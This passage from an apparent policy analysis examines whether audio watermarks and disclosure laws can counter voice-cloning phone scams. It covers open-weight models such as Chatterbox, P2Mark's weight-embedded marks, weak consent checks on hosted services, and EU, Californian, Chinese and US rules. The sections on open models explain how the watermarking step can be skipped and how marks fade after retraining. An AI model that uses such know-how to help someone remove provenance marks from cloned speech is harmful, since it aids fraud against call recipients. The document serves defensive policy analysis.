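A commercial detector had a milder version of the problem. It wrongly flagged 4 of 100 real English recordings as fake, and 13 of 100 after the researchers added a watermark. The vendor confirmed that its training data included a lot of synthetic speech with that watermark. The product still caught nearly all the fakes in the test, with or without the watermark, so the harm was to real speakers.

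Müller and Debus remedied this by retraining their detector on marked and unmarked copies of both real and fake speech, so that the watermark no longer helped it tell real from fake. Adding a watermark to real speech then changed the false-alarm rate by less than one percentage point. Vendors would need to retrain their detectors this way before phone companies adopted systems that mark live human callers, such as those of Hao and Rabhi and their colleagues. Otherwise, a mark meant to show that a caller is genuine might make a detector flag the call as fake.

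## Voice models anyone can download and run

A watermark detector can find only the marks that somebody added. A hosted voice service adds its mark on its own servers, so its customers never receive an unmarked copy. Scammers can avoid this by using an open-weight voice model, a speech generator whose parameters (weights) anyone can download and run. Some of these models can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. Whoever runs one controls every step that produces the audio, including watermarking.

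### Chatterbox and its default watermark

Chatterbox, a family of open-weight voice models from Resemble AI, by default marks every clip with a watermark called PerTh, short for "perceptual threshold". Like AudioSeal, PerTh hides a quiet signal under louder sounds at nearby frequencies. The product page, Resemble AI's *Chatterbox*, offers voice cloning from five seconds of audio, with no sign-up and no limit on use. The software's MIT license lets people use, change and republish it with very few conditions.

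*Chatterbox Multilingual v3* (Jin, 2026) introduced a 25-language version of Chatterbox in June. Jin argues that adding a mark has so little downside that there is no reason to leave it off, and says that Resemble AI designed its mark, PerTh, to survive compression, editing and phone codecs. But the company had not yet published systematic tests against deliberate attempts to remove it. PerTh is also a zero-bit mark, so it shows that Chatterbox made a clip, but not which version or which user.

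A default like this probably works well for honest users. Someone making an audiobook has no reason to remove an inaudible signal and may not know it is there. But a scammer who wants unmarked audio can get it easily, because Chatterbox adds PerTh after generating the speech, so an unmarked copy briefly exists on the user's own computer. Ren, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *P2Mark*, point out that a user can take the audio before the watermarking step by changing a few lines of code. They say users can also skip the watermark in systems that blend it into the model's description of the sound before producing audio. Making the watermark more durable doesn't help in either case, because the audio never receives it.

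Researchers routinely turn these marks off for legitimate reasons. To build a public collection of about 7,000 clips, Müller and Debus generated speech with six open systems, three of them from Resemble AI. They disabled the built-in watermarking because they needed matching copies with and without a mark. Müller is affiliated with Resemble AI.

The company's product page says removing the watermark is "explicitly against the intended use". It also says users may modify the weights, and the company cannot see what they do on their own machines. Even an honest business might never add the mark because, according to Jin, customers who run Chatterbox through NVIDIA's packaged version for businesses have to ask Resemble AI for a separate key if they want watermarking.

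PerTh's detector is free and public too, so any phone company could use it to check calls for the mark. But a scammer could also use it to make sure a clip has no mark before calling anyone.

### Marks trained into the weights

A developer can avoid a separate watermarking step by changing the model so that its output already contains the watermark. P2Mark does this in the waveform decoder, which turns a description of the sound into audio as the last step of speech generation.

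Ren and colleagues start with a finished decoder and freeze its weights. They add a small set of new weights, called an adapter, and train it together with a detector until the detector can read a message in the audio. Before releasing the model, the developer chooses a message and merges the adapter into the original weights. For each layer of the decoder that has an adapter, the released weights are

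*W*′ = *W* + *BSA*,

where *W* is the original weights, *A* and *B* are the trained adapter, and *S* is a set of scaling factors that encodes the message. Users receive only *W*′. They can't subtract the mark unless they know *BSA* or can get the original *W* somewhere else. The developer can put a different message in each release without training again.

On 1,000 clips of English audiobook speech, the detector recovered the 16-bit message with an accuracy of 1.00 for both decoders. It did equally well with 32 bits, but training was difficult at 64. The effect on sound quality was small, with PESQ scores falling from 3.25 to 3.21 for one decoder and from 3.52 to 3.48 for the other.

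The mark survived MP3 compression and echo almost perfectly, but white noise reduced the share of bits read correctly to 55 to 60 percent. A filter that removed everything above 500 hertz reduced it to 50 percent, the same as guessing. That filter is much harsher than a phone line, and AudioSeal and WavMark failed the same test. Ren and colleagues did not test a phone line, but they suspect that their mark is mostly in the higher frequencies, which suggests it may do poorly on phone calls.

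Ren and colleagues claim in their introduction that attackers "remain unable to remove or tamper with" the mark even with all the code and weights. In their conclusion, they claim only that users can't remove it by simply altering the code. The experiments support the second claim better, because they include no attempt to remove the mark by changing the weights. Ren and colleagues leave attacks by people with full access to the model for future work. A user might also be able to replace the marked decoder with an unmarked one that accepts the same input.

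Two other methods put the mark in the model itself. One adds a watermark to all the training recordings, so that the model learns to reproduce it. Ren and colleagues object that this can lower the quality of the training data and is hard to apply to an existing model. The other, HiFi-GANw, retrains the decoder around a single fixed message. In tests reported in *VocBulwark* (Liu, Li and Yin, 2026), it recovered 98.9 percent of the bits, but the PESQ score fell from 3.66 to 2.59, a far larger loss of quality than P2Mark's.

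Some newer work has gone back to protecting hosted services. VocBulwark adds a separate module to a frozen decoder and recovers about 99.9 percent or more of a 100-bit message, but it assumes that the attacker has no access to the model. *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes a system that gives each registered user of a service a separate code. The system recovered an average of 87.6 percent of the bits after other speech models had rebuilt the audio. It too assumes that attackers have only the finished speech. These systems could help a hosted service identify a customer, but they were not built to protect a model that scammers can download.

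**Further training.** People often train open models further, for example to improve an accent, so a mark in the weights might fade even if nobody wants to remove it. Ren and colleagues did not test this. The closest evidence comes from text models, where the watermark is a slight preference for certain words. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, measured how much marked text a detector could still find after further training, at a 5 percent false-alarm rate:

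| Further training | Their watermark | Best earlier watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 300 steps | 70% | 48% |
| 1,500 steps | 37% | 23% |

Two other studies also show that a watermark's design affects how well it survives further training. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports that every watermark it tested on the text model Llama-2-7B weakened over 2,500 training steps, although its own remained the easiest to detect. *MarkTune* (2025) reports that its mark kept "substantial detection power" after 1,500 steps. None of these results shows that a mark can survive unlimited training. A 5 percent false-alarm rate would also be far too high for checking ordinary phone calls.

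Xue and colleagues found that training on ordinary text erased the mark, while training on marked text preserved it. Training a speech model on ordinary recordings might also erase its mark. But P2Mark's mark is in the decoder, so it might survive if someone who only wants a better accent trains other parts of the model. Researchers could settle this by retraining a marked speech model in the ways people normally do and measuring how much of the mark remains.

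A mark in the weights would still improve on Chatterbox's default, because removing it would take more skill than changing a few lines of code. That might stop many small-time scammers. However, once one skilled person removes the mark and publishes the result, everyone else can download the unmarked copy.

### What a phone company can lose

Phone companies need several things that other organizations can take away. Someone running a downloaded voice model needs none of them.

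| A phone company needs | How it can lose it | Someone running a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | The FCC can bar it from getting numbers directly, or its supplier can cut it off | Needs no number to generate speech |
| Connections to other phone companies | Those companies can refuse its calls | Can generate speech without connecting to anyone |
| A certificate for signing calls | The Governance Authority can revoke the token it needs to get one | Needs no certificate, and the software works without a mark |
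| An entry in the FCC's robocall database | The FCC can delete it | Does not have to register anywhere |

In practice, these controls over phone companies are often weak. The Governance Authority rarely expels companies for false attestations, and some companies come back under new names. But the controls can work quickly. Sixteen days after the fake Biden calls, the FCC threatened to let other phone companies block Lingo's traffic. No agency has similar control over a person with a copy of Chatterbox.

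A call signature identifies the company that signed the call, which can usually identify its customer, while a PerTh mark identifies only the software. *Why a former voice AI company went all in on deepfake detection* (Ahmed, 2026) reports more than 17 million downloads of Resemble AI's open models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. That figure doesn't show how many people use Chatterbox, because it covers all the company's open models and probably includes many repeat downloads. But it suggests that investigators would learn little from finding PerTh in a scam call. ElevenLabs had an account to ban after the Biden calls, but Resemble AI has no account for someone who downloaded Chatterbox without signing up.

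Phone companies have to keep qualifying for new signing certificates because the old ones expire, but a downloaded voice model has no expiry date. Resemble AI stopped selling voice generation to new customers in August 2026, but its Chatterbox model is still public as an unsupported archive. Existing copies would keep working even if the company deleted the archive. Jin said in June that marks identifying the customer and the model version were on the way. Chatterbox probably won't get them because it no longer receives updates, and people could keep using older copies even if the marks were added.

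**Makers abroad.** A call from abroad has to enter through a US gateway provider, which the FCC can punish. But people in the United States can download a foreign voice model without any American company having to vouch for it, and some good models come from abroad. Ren and colleagues list CosyVoice, from the Chinese company Alibaba, among the systems that can clone a voice from a sample, and one of the six systems in Müller and Debus's collection comes from Kyutai, a French laboratory. A US rule about watermarks could reach American developers and still leave scammers with plenty of foreign models to choose from.

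### Whether open models clone voices well enough

Available evidence suggests that, at least in English, open models clone voices well enough that quality gives scammers little reason to stay with hosted services.

Resemble AI commissioned a blind comparison of Chatterbox and ElevenLabs. Both systems cloned voices from clips of 7 to 20 seconds and read the same text. Listeners preferred Chatterbox in 63.75 percent of responses and ElevenLabs in 27.5 percent, and had no preference in the rest. The percentages are all multiples of 1.25, which would fit 80 responses. If there were 80 independent responses, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way, so Chatterbox's lead would be unlikely to be due to chance.

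The bigger problems are that Resemble AI was testing its own product and that preference is a poor measure of a clone, since a listener can prefer a voice that sounds less like the real person. The comparison assessed natural, high-quality speech, and it predates the newest models. A better test for this purpose would play both clones over a phone line to people who know the speaker, but neither company appears to have published one.

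Quality also depends heavily on the language. Jin used transcription software to check whether the June version of Chatterbox said the right words. The character error rate was 0.65 percent in English but over 70 percent in Korean and Vietnamese, and Jin advises against commercial use in those two languages. These scores measure intelligibility, not how much the clone sounds like the speaker.

A family-emergency scam may not need the best voice clone, since the supposed relative speaks only briefly and call centers have run the same scam with human callers. A hosted service with slightly better clones would therefore offer these scammers little extra.

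Hardware is not much of a barrier either. According to Resemble AI's *Chatterbox TTS*, the smallest model in the family generates English speech three times faster than real time on an ordinary eight-core processor. The company doesn't list cloning among that model's features, but a scammer could use a larger model to prepare a ten-second clip in advance, which doesn't require real-time speed.

### Why many scammers may still use hosted services

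Hosted services are easier to use because a customer can upload a recording on a web page, type a sentence and download the result without installing anything. The magician who made the fake Biden recording used one.

Justin Brookman, who directs technology policy at the product-testing nonprofit Consumer Reports, told a Senate subcommittee that scammers mostly use commercially available AI tools, many of them free or very cheap, rather than building their own (*Statement of Justin Brookman*, 2025). This is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether scammers prefer hosted services to downloaded voice models, because someone who downloads a free model hasn't built a tool either. He also mentions overseas criminals who already use real-time face and voice swapping in romance scams, so at least some groups will put up with complicated software.

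For now, scammers have little reason to leave hosted services because many of the safeguards are weak. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* announced the results of a test in March 2025, and Brookman's testimony gives more detail. Researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio on six services:

| Service | Check on the speaker's consent | Were a name and email enough to open an account? |
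|---|---|---|
| Descript | Recording of a set phrase | Yes |
| ElevenLabs | Tick box or similar statement | No |
| Lovo | Tick box or similar statement | Yes |
| PlayHT | Tick box or similar statement | Yes |
| Resemble AI | Recording of a set phrase | No |
| Speechify | Tick box or similar statement | Yes |

The researchers easily made clones on the four services that relied on the customer's word. The recorded phrases made cloning harder, but not impossible. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that, according to Consumer Reports, people could easily bypass Descript's check.

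Resemble AI was the only company with both a recorded consent check and a stricter sign-up, but these applied only to its hosted service, which no longer accepts new customers. Anyone can still use Chatterbox, its downloadable voice model, without either check. In their place, the product page has only an instruction to choose a voice the user has permission to clone.

Consumer Reports recommended that services collect a credit card number, watermark their audio and block phrases common in scams. At least one of the six still appeared to do very little in 2026. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), written with law students at UCLA, says that Speechify asks customers to read a script aloud but doesn't check whether they read the right words. Customers can upload a recording instead. The group says it generated several known scam messages, including one from a crying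 grandchild who has been in a car accident and needs $5,000 for bail. It also cloned Biden's voice from a speech and recreated the New Hampshire robocall.

These are allegations about one company by an advocacy group, the Consumer Federation of America (2026), which filed them with the FTC and state attorneys general to prompt an investigation. But the tests are simple enough for those agencies to repeat. The group also says that no digital trail connects a Speechify account to a real person. That seems too strong, since voice cloning is part of a paid plan and a payment usually leaves a record, although a scammer could use a stolen card.

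Better safeguards on hosted services would probably stop some scammers. Someone trying the scam for the first time might give up if a service asked for a credit card and a live recording of the speaker. An organized call center that already employs openers, closers and couriers could more easily pay someone to set up a downloaded model. It could also avoid the setup by renting access from a middleman who runs a model without a watermark.

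### Controls on model downloads and phone calls

Sites that distribute models can add some of the checks that an open release lacks. Users must log in and agree to share their contact information before they can download the smallest Chatterbox model from Hugging Face. A site could also refuse to host voice-cloning models that have no mark in their weights, or take down copies from which users have removed the mark. Most people look for models on a few well-known sites, so such rules could make unmarked models noticeably harder to find.

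The rules would do less to stop someone who is determined to find a voice model. A user can give false contact details, and the MIT license lets people who have downloaded Chatterbox republish it elsewhere. After the download, a hosting site's operators also can't tell whether the user removes the watermarking step or uses the audio in a scam call.

The phone call offers a better chance to intervene than the voice model, because a scammer who runs a model at home still needs a phone company to reach an ordinary phone number. Every company on the call's route is subject to FCC rules. Blocking, tracebacks and caller checks work the same way whether the voice comes from ElevenLabs, an unmarked copy of Chatterbox or a human actor. A traceback, rather than audio analysis, led investigators to Steve Kramer.

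This is a strong argument against giving up on fighting phone fraud because of open models. However, it supports better control of phone calls more than it supports watermarks, and it doesn't cover calls made entirely within a messaging app, which don't need to pass through the phone network.

Phone companies could also use deepfake detectors, which don't need a mark. The commercial detector that Müller and Debus tested did well on unmarked fakes, but its vendor had trained it on speech from three of Resemble AI's open models. It may do worse on speech from unfamiliar models, and the test did not use phone calls.

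### How switching would reduce the number of flagged calls

A rough calculation shows how much depends on which tools scammers choose. For scam calls that use a cloned voice,

share of calls flagged = share made with marking tools × share of marks that survive × share of phones that check.

Suppose that 40 percent of cloned-voice scam calls use a tool that adds a mark, 70 percent of the marks survive the phone line, and half of all phones check for them. Detectors would then flag 14 percent of the calls (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5). If scammers changed tools and only 10 percent of the calls started with a mark, detectors would flag 3.5 percent.

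All these inputs are guesses, since nobody has measured which tools phone scammers use. The calculation is still useful for comparing possible improvements:

| Situation | Made with marking tools | Marks that survive | Phones that check | Calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 70% | 50% | 14% |
| More hosted services add marks | 80% | 70% | 50% | 28% |
| Scammers switch tools | 10% | 70% | 50% | 3.5% |
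| They switch, but every mark survives | 10% | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| They switch, but every mark survives and every phone checks | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

After the switch, even a perfect watermark and a detector on every phone would flag only 10 percent of calls, compared with 14 percent under the imperfect system at the start. Lasting marks in the weights of open models could recover some of the loss. If a third of the 90 percent of calls without a mark came from models with such marks, the share of marked calls would return to 40 percent. Detectors would again flag 14 percent of calls, assuming the original survival rate and half of phones checking. Many developers would have to adopt these marks, and few users could remove them.

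The numbers in the formula also affect one another, because scammers have more to gain by avoiding marks when more phones check for them. If half of phones check, a scammer who uses a marking tool can expect detectors to flag 35 percent of his calls (0.7 × 0.5), which is a good reason to change tools. If only 5 percent of phones checked, detectors would flag 3.5 percent of his calls, and he might not bother to change. But with 40 percent of scammers using marking tools, the system would then flag only 1.4 percent of all cloned-voice scam calls.

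British scammers seem to have responded to blocking similarly, by moving from landline to mobile numbers. Switching voice tools may be even easier, because it requires no new phone company or numbers. The scammers who don't switch will probably lack the skill, make only a few calls or not know that their audio is watermarked. A watermark could still help to catch them.

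## Laws that require AI-generated speech to be marked or announced

Resemble AI put a watermark in Chatterbox voluntarily, but several governments now require such marks. Some also require an announcement that a voice is artificial. These rules apply mainly to the companies that make speech generators and the people who use them. None of the rules below requires phone companies to check calls for a mark.

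| | European Union | California | China | US call rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | September 1, 2025 | 1991 law, applied to AI voices in February 2024 |
| Who must act | Makers of AI systems and professional users | Makers of systems with over a million monthly users, and hosting sites from 2027 | Online AI services, platforms and people who post | Callers |
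| Type of mark | Machine-readable, plus a spoken notice in some cases | Machine-readable, with an audible notice if the user wants one | Both, with an exception | Spoken name of whoever is responsible for the call |
| Live phone speech | Covered | No separate rule | No separate rule | Covered |
| Open-weight models | Complete systems covered, bare models not | Hosting sites may not knowingly offer systems that add no mark | No separate rule | Makes no difference, since the duty is the caller's |
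| Enforcement | Mostly national authorities | State and local government lawyers | Several agencies | FCC, states and people who get the calls |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | Set by other laws | FCC fines, or $500 to $1,500 per call in private suits |

### Three European duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains three duties that matter for phone calls:

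1. The maker of an AI system that talks with people must design it to tell them that it is AI.
2. The maker of a system that generates audio must put a machine-readable mark in the output and make a detector available.
3. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, which can include a cloned voice, must disclose that it is artificial.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the deadline for meeting the marking duty to December 2, 2026, for systems already on the market before August 2. The regulation took effect six days before the original deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

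The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the duties apply. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the guidelines, an AI agent on the phone should state at the start that it is AI. A tone or an inaudible watermark is not enough by itself. The agent must also disclose what it is if someone asks, and it will probably have to repeat the notice in riskier situations, such as long conversations with elderly people.

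A family-emergency scam could avoid the first duty by using a prepared clip of a sobbing daughter, because the clip doesn't interact with the listener. The maker of the speech generator would still have to mark the clip, and a professional user would have to disclose that it was fake. The disclosure duty does not cover purely personal use, but the European Commission counts any activity that regularly earns someone money as professional. A call center that makes its money from scams would therefore seem to have a duty to disclose its cloned voices, although it will ignore that duty.

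Live speech may be exempt from marking if nobody records or passes on the audio, marking isn't technically feasible, and the listener knows the voice is artificial. The European Commission gives video games and virtual reality as examples. A voice service would have trouble using this exemption for phone calls if its competitors were already watermarking live speech.

The guidelines also address two of the privacy problems that watermarks raise. They exempt customized voices that let people with disabilities communicate, as long as the voices don't change the meaning of what the person wanted to say. The marking process also should not handle information about who created the audio. This protects customers but probably rules out a watermark with an account code, the kind that would help investigators most.

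### The European code of practice

Makers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in June 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), the code usually requires at least two marks on audio: signed metadata and an inaudible watermark. Metadata is stored in the file, so only the watermark could reach someone listening on the phone.

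The code does not guarantee that the watermark will survive a phone call. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that no widely accepted tests exist yet, so makers will at first rely on their own. A company could test its watermark thoroughly on podcasts and social media clips but never try it on a mobile call.

Detection may become easier. Freshfields reports that companies following the code must make their watermark detectors work together by February 2, 2027. One way is to add a readable signal that tells software which detector to use. A phone company could then avoid running a dozen detectors on every call, if the signal survived the phone line. The European Commission would eventually like detectors to run on people's own devices, which would protect privacy but make the detector harder to keep secret.

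By about September 2026, the European Commission had listed 95 signatories to the makers' section, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the six voice-cloning companies that Consumer Reports tested, only Resemble AI was on the list. The other five must still comply with Article 50 if they serve the EU, but they need another way to show that they do.

The European rules are weakest for open-weight models. Article 50 covers a complete AI system even if it has a free license, but it doesn't cover a bare model that others build into their own systems. The European Commission only encourages the maker of such a model to add a mark. It is unclear whether Chatterbox counts as a system or a bare model, since people download the model together with the software that runs it. The code's first draft suggested training marks into the weights of open models, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025).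 Under the final version, makers of standalone models may join voluntarily, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*.

Someone who modifies a system and offers it under their own name becomes the maker of a new system and has the same duties. A middleman who sold Europeans access to an unmarked copy of Chatterbox would therefore break the law, even if Resemble AI had done nothing wrong.

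Phone companies have no duty under Article 50 of the EU AI Act if they only transmit other people's audio. The European Commission strongly encourages companies in that position to preserve marks and help people detect them. It does not name phone companies, but their role fits the description.

### Marking in California and China

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and amended it in October 2025 to delay its start from January to August 2026. The Act covers makers of generative AI systems that are available in the state and have more than a million monthly users. These makers must offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems generate. Where feasible, the disclosure must include the maker's name, the system and version, the time, and a unique identifier. Makers must also give users the option to add a disclosure that people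 can see or hear.

If a maker licenses its system to another company, the contract must require that company to keep the marking function. A maker that learns a licensee has disabled the function must revoke the license within 96 hours. A phone company can similarly lose its right to sign calls. Revocation works much better against a business customer than against an anonymous person who downloaded the model.

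Under the 2025 amendment, sites that offer generative AI systems for download may not, from January 1, 2027, knowingly provide one that doesn't add the required disclosures. Of the four rules, only this one directly targets the distribution of open weights, but it can't control what people do after the download. The amendment also requires large online platforms to preserve and display provenance information, but it excludes telecommunications services.

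Since January 2025, a separate California law has required certain automated calls that play a recorded message to begin with a natural voice that tells people if the message uses an AI-generated voice. The duty falls on the caller, so it applies whether the voice came from a hosted service or a downloaded model.

China's labeling measures, issued by four government agencies, cover online services that generate content. They require an audible label on synthetic speech, either a spoken notice or a short pattern of sounds. The accompanying national standard uses the Morse code for "AI" as the pattern. Most people would hear only four beeps, and the pattern alone would not be enough on a phone call under European guidelines.

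Chinese services must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden labels and warn users about content that is or may be synthetic. That check wouldn't detect a synthetic voice on an ordinary phone call, because no file is uploaded.

A Chinese service may leave out the audible label at a customer's request if it explains the customer's own duty to label the content and keeps a record of the request for at least six months. This exception is sensible for a film studio, but a scammer could also use it to get a clip without the audible label, though the request would be on record. The measures ban malicious removal of labels and tools for removing them, but leave punishment to other laws.

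### US limits on artificial voices

The main US rule comes from the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". On February 8, 2024, 18 days after the fake Biden calls, the FCC ruled that this phrase includes voices generated by AI. Callers therefore generally need consent to use such a voice, except in cases such as emergencies. They must also state at the start of the message who is responsible for the call, but they don't have to say that the voice is AI-generated.

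The ruling is useful because it required no new law and applies to a single call as well as a mass campaign. But in June 2025 the Supreme Court decided, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, that trial courts in private suits don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act. Most judges would probably still consider a generated voice artificial. They might find it harder to decide whether a voice is artificial when a person speaks live through software that makes him sound like someone else, since a human is choosing the words.

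In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to say at the start of a call that it used an AI-generated voice, and to get consent that specifically covered such calls. The proposal would exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use AI to speak on the phone from both requirements. The FCC does not appear to have adopted the proposal.

However, AP's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reported in October that the FCC was weighing a conservative group's request to loosen its limits on political robocalls, including those with AI-generated voices. More of these calls would make a watermark less useful as a warning, because a larger share of marked calls would come from lawful campaigns.

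### A cloned voice from abroad

Suppose a man outside the United States and the EU downloads Chatterbox and deletes the step that adds the watermark. He clones the daughter's voice from a video, plays ten seconds of sobbing to her mother in Ocala over an internet call, and then poses as the lawyer in his own voice. The call enters the country through a US gateway provider.

| Who | Duty | What it achieves here |
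|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Possibly the EU and California marking rules | The original software adds a mark, but the man removes it |
| Hosting site | California's rule from 2027 | The site offers the version that adds a mark |
| Caller | US rules on consent, identification, spoofing and fraud | He breaks them from another country |
| Gateway provider | US rules on signing, tracebacks and illegal traffic | Investigators can identify it and regulators can punish it |
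| Terminating provider | US rules on signature checks and blocking | It may block the call, but need not check the voice |

The man has the clearest duty. The 1991 Act covers people abroad who call someone in the United States, so he needs the mother's consent to play the clip. The FCC's *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) also cites the ban on using misleading caller ID to defraud, which he breaks if he displays the daughter's number. But neither rule is likely to deter someone who is already committing fraud.

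The maker and the hosting site could follow every marking rule and still not prevent this call. But California's law may cause trouble for Chatterbox, because the model's PerTh watermark carries no message and so can't provide the version, time and identifier that the law requires. If the model has no other way to provide them, a hosting site might have to decide in January whether it can keep offering the model to Californians.

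The gateway provider is the only company in the call chain that both connects directly to the foreign traffic and is easy for US authorities to reach. Its duties concern the call rather than the voice. The FCC has proposed telling people when a call comes from abroad and using that information to decide which calls to block. A "foreign call" label might make a mother suspicious of a caller who sounds like her daughter and says she just crashed her car in Tampa. The label would not require any mark in the audio, but a scammer could try to avoid it by starting the call through a US phone company.

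The marking laws would help more if the man used a hosted service. A large service available in California would have to put a hidden disclosure in the clip, and one offered in the EU would have to mark it too. Providers would probably find it simpler to mark every clip than to keep an unmarked version for customers elsewhere. The mother still wouldn't get a warning unless her phone's maker or her phone company chose to check for the mark.

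### Lawful callers who announce themselves

Even if scammers ignore these laws, most honest callers will comply, which could make the remaining calls easier to judge. A watermark alone is weak evidence of a scam, because most marked voices will belong to legitimate businesses such as dentists' offices and delivery companies. If lawful AI callers also announced themselves, a marked voice that made no announcement would be much more suspicious.

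Take the earlier example of a million calls, with 10,000 from lawful AI agents and 100 from scammers who use marked clones. If *a* is the share of lawful agents that announce themselves and no scammer does, then a perfect detector would find that the scam share of unannounced marked calls is

100 / (100 + 10,000(1 − *a*)).

The table also shows results for a detector that finds 90 percent of marked voices and has a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate on human speech.

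| Lawful AI callers that announce themselves | Scam share with a perfect detector | Scam share with the imperfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 9% | 5% |
| 99% | 50% | 8% |

The announcement becomes a strong clue only when compliance by honest callers is very high. At that point, the main problem with the imperfect detector is false alarms on human callers. The figures also assume that all scammers use tools that add marks, so the real benefit would be smaller.

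Announcing that a voice is AI-generated helps most when a scam depends on the voice belonging to a particular person, such as the victim's daughter, because the announcement exposes the lie. It helps less when the scammer impersonates a bank. The scammer could truthfully introduce "an AI-powered assistant", falsely claim that it works for the bank's fraud department, and ask about a declined purchase. People may find this more convincing once real banks make similar calls.

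Another risk is that people who get used to artificial voices announcing themselves may take a missing announcement as a sign that a voice is human. The mother in Ocala would then have one more reason to believe the clip. This seems a good reason to teach people that only honest callers can be expected to make the announcement, but it's hard to know how many would remember that while hearing what sounds like their child crying.

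### An easier case to prove

Laws that require callers to get consent for an AI voice or announce it can also be easier to enforce. To fine Steve Kramer for spoofing, the FCC had to show a wrongful purpose, such as an intent to defraud or cause harm. New Hampshire's prosecutors had to persuade a jury that the state's election laws covered his message, and they failed. Under the 1991 Act, it is usually enough to show that a caller used an artificial voice without the required consent. An announcement rule would be even easier to enforce, because a recording of the call would show whether the caller made the announcement.

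Somebody would still have to prove that the voice was artificial. This was easy in Kramer's case because the magician who made the voice explained how he did it. In other cases, a watermark or a voice service's records could provide the proof, so the marking laws might help enforce the calling rules even if nobody checked for marks during the call.

The simpler charge would be most useful against companies that want to stay in business. Voice Broadcasting edited Kramer's recording before it placed the calls. If the law had required it to announce AI voices, its staff would have had a reason to ask whether Biden had really recorded the message. Other telemarketers would have a similar reason to ask clients whether their recordings use AI voices.

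A marking law would do much less against a scam call center abroad. Wire fraud already carries up to 20 years in prison under US law, so in such cases prosecutors mainly need to find the callers and get them into court. Even though Kramer lived in the United States, the government hadn't collected his $6 million fine.

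## Proving who is calling instead of marking synthetic speech

A watermark can warn people only if the scammer's software adds it. Honest callers can instead prove who they are, and the person answering can treat everyone else as unknown. A scammer then gains nothing by leaving the proof out and has to forge or steal it. A downloaded voice model doesn't help him do that, because even a perfect copy of a daughter's voice doesn't contain her phone company's private key or any secret she shares with her mother.

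### When a missing proof means something

Honest callers have a reason to take part because they want people to pick up. But until nearly all of them do, a missing proof is only weak evidence against a caller, as a missing call signature is now. Xfinity's help page *Carrier verified calls* gives the company's phone customers the same caution about its verified mark.

For calls from strangers, wide coverage depends on thousands of phone companies, but two people who know each other don't have to wait for those companies. If a daughter's phone almost always sends her mother proof of who is calling, then from the first day the mother can be suspicious of anyone who calls claiming to be her daughter without that proof, even if nobody else in the country uses the system.

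### A verified name on the screen

The FCC's October 2025 proposal addresses calls from strangers. If a terminating provider tells a customer's phone that a call has an A-level attestation, it would also have to send the caller's verified name. The FCC reasons that a check mark beside a number alone does little good, because people may think it means the call is not a scam.

The main way to send a caller's name is Rich Call Data, an extension of STIR/SHAKEN. The originating provider puts the name in a signed token, as it does with the phone number, and can add a logo or the reason for the call. The terminating provider checks the signature and passes the information to the recipient's phone. The name therefore comes from the caller's side instead of a database lookup.

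Displaying a caller's name helps only if somebody checks it. The ATIS standard for Rich Call Data requires vetted information and an A-level attestation, while the underlying internet standard only recommends vetting. The FCC proposes to require "reasonable measures" and asks what those should be. One option it raises is a contract in which customers promise to supply only accurate names, much like the form Lingo relied on for numbers. On many family mobile plans, the account holder chooses the name for each line, and nobody verifies it.

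A phone company could also comply by stopping sending check marks, because the rule would apply only to companies that choose to send them. The FCC asks whether companies would do this. It published the proposal in the Federal Register in December 2025 and does not appear to have adopted it.

The available tests mostly measure whether people answer. In a TNS survey that the FCC cites, 73 percent of people said they would answer a call that showed the caller's name. Adding a logo raised that to 76 percent, and adding the reason for the call raised it to 78 percent. TransUnion, which also sells branded calling, says customers are up to 105 percent more likely to answer a branded call. These figures matter to businesses whose calls go unanswered, but they don't show that names prevent fraud, because scammers also want people to answer.

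A call in a cloned voice from the daughter's own line would pass caller attestation, and so would one from a line that a criminal had taken over in a SIM swap. A scammer could also register a company with a reassuring name, rent a number and have both verified accurately. Several commenters warned the FCC that knowing who a caller is doesn't make the call lawful.

The caller's name also has to reach the recipient's phone. Rich Call Data doesn't work on non-IP networks, and Adei and colleagues point out that any carrier on the route that doesn't take part can strip it. In their example, 50 of the more than 7,300 US phone companies want to offer branded calling but can't do so reliably, because call routes change often and the other companies handle many of their calls. Adei and colleagues propose Sidecar, a system that sends the data by a path that bypasses those companies and adds only a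 fraction of a second to call setup.

### A shared key in the sound of the call

CallShield, the system that Rabhi and colleagues built, needs no help from phone companies. The daughter and mother install it on their phones and agree on a secret key beforehand. The phones then exchange hidden messages in the sound of the call:

1. The daughter's phone hides a short start signal in her speech.
2. The mother's phone hides a challenge in the mother's speech. It consists of a random 64-bit number *N* and a 64-bit code *S* for that call.
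3. The daughter's phone combines the challenge with the secret key *K* and sends back a response.
4. The mother's phone does the same calculation, compares the results and sends a finish signal if they match.

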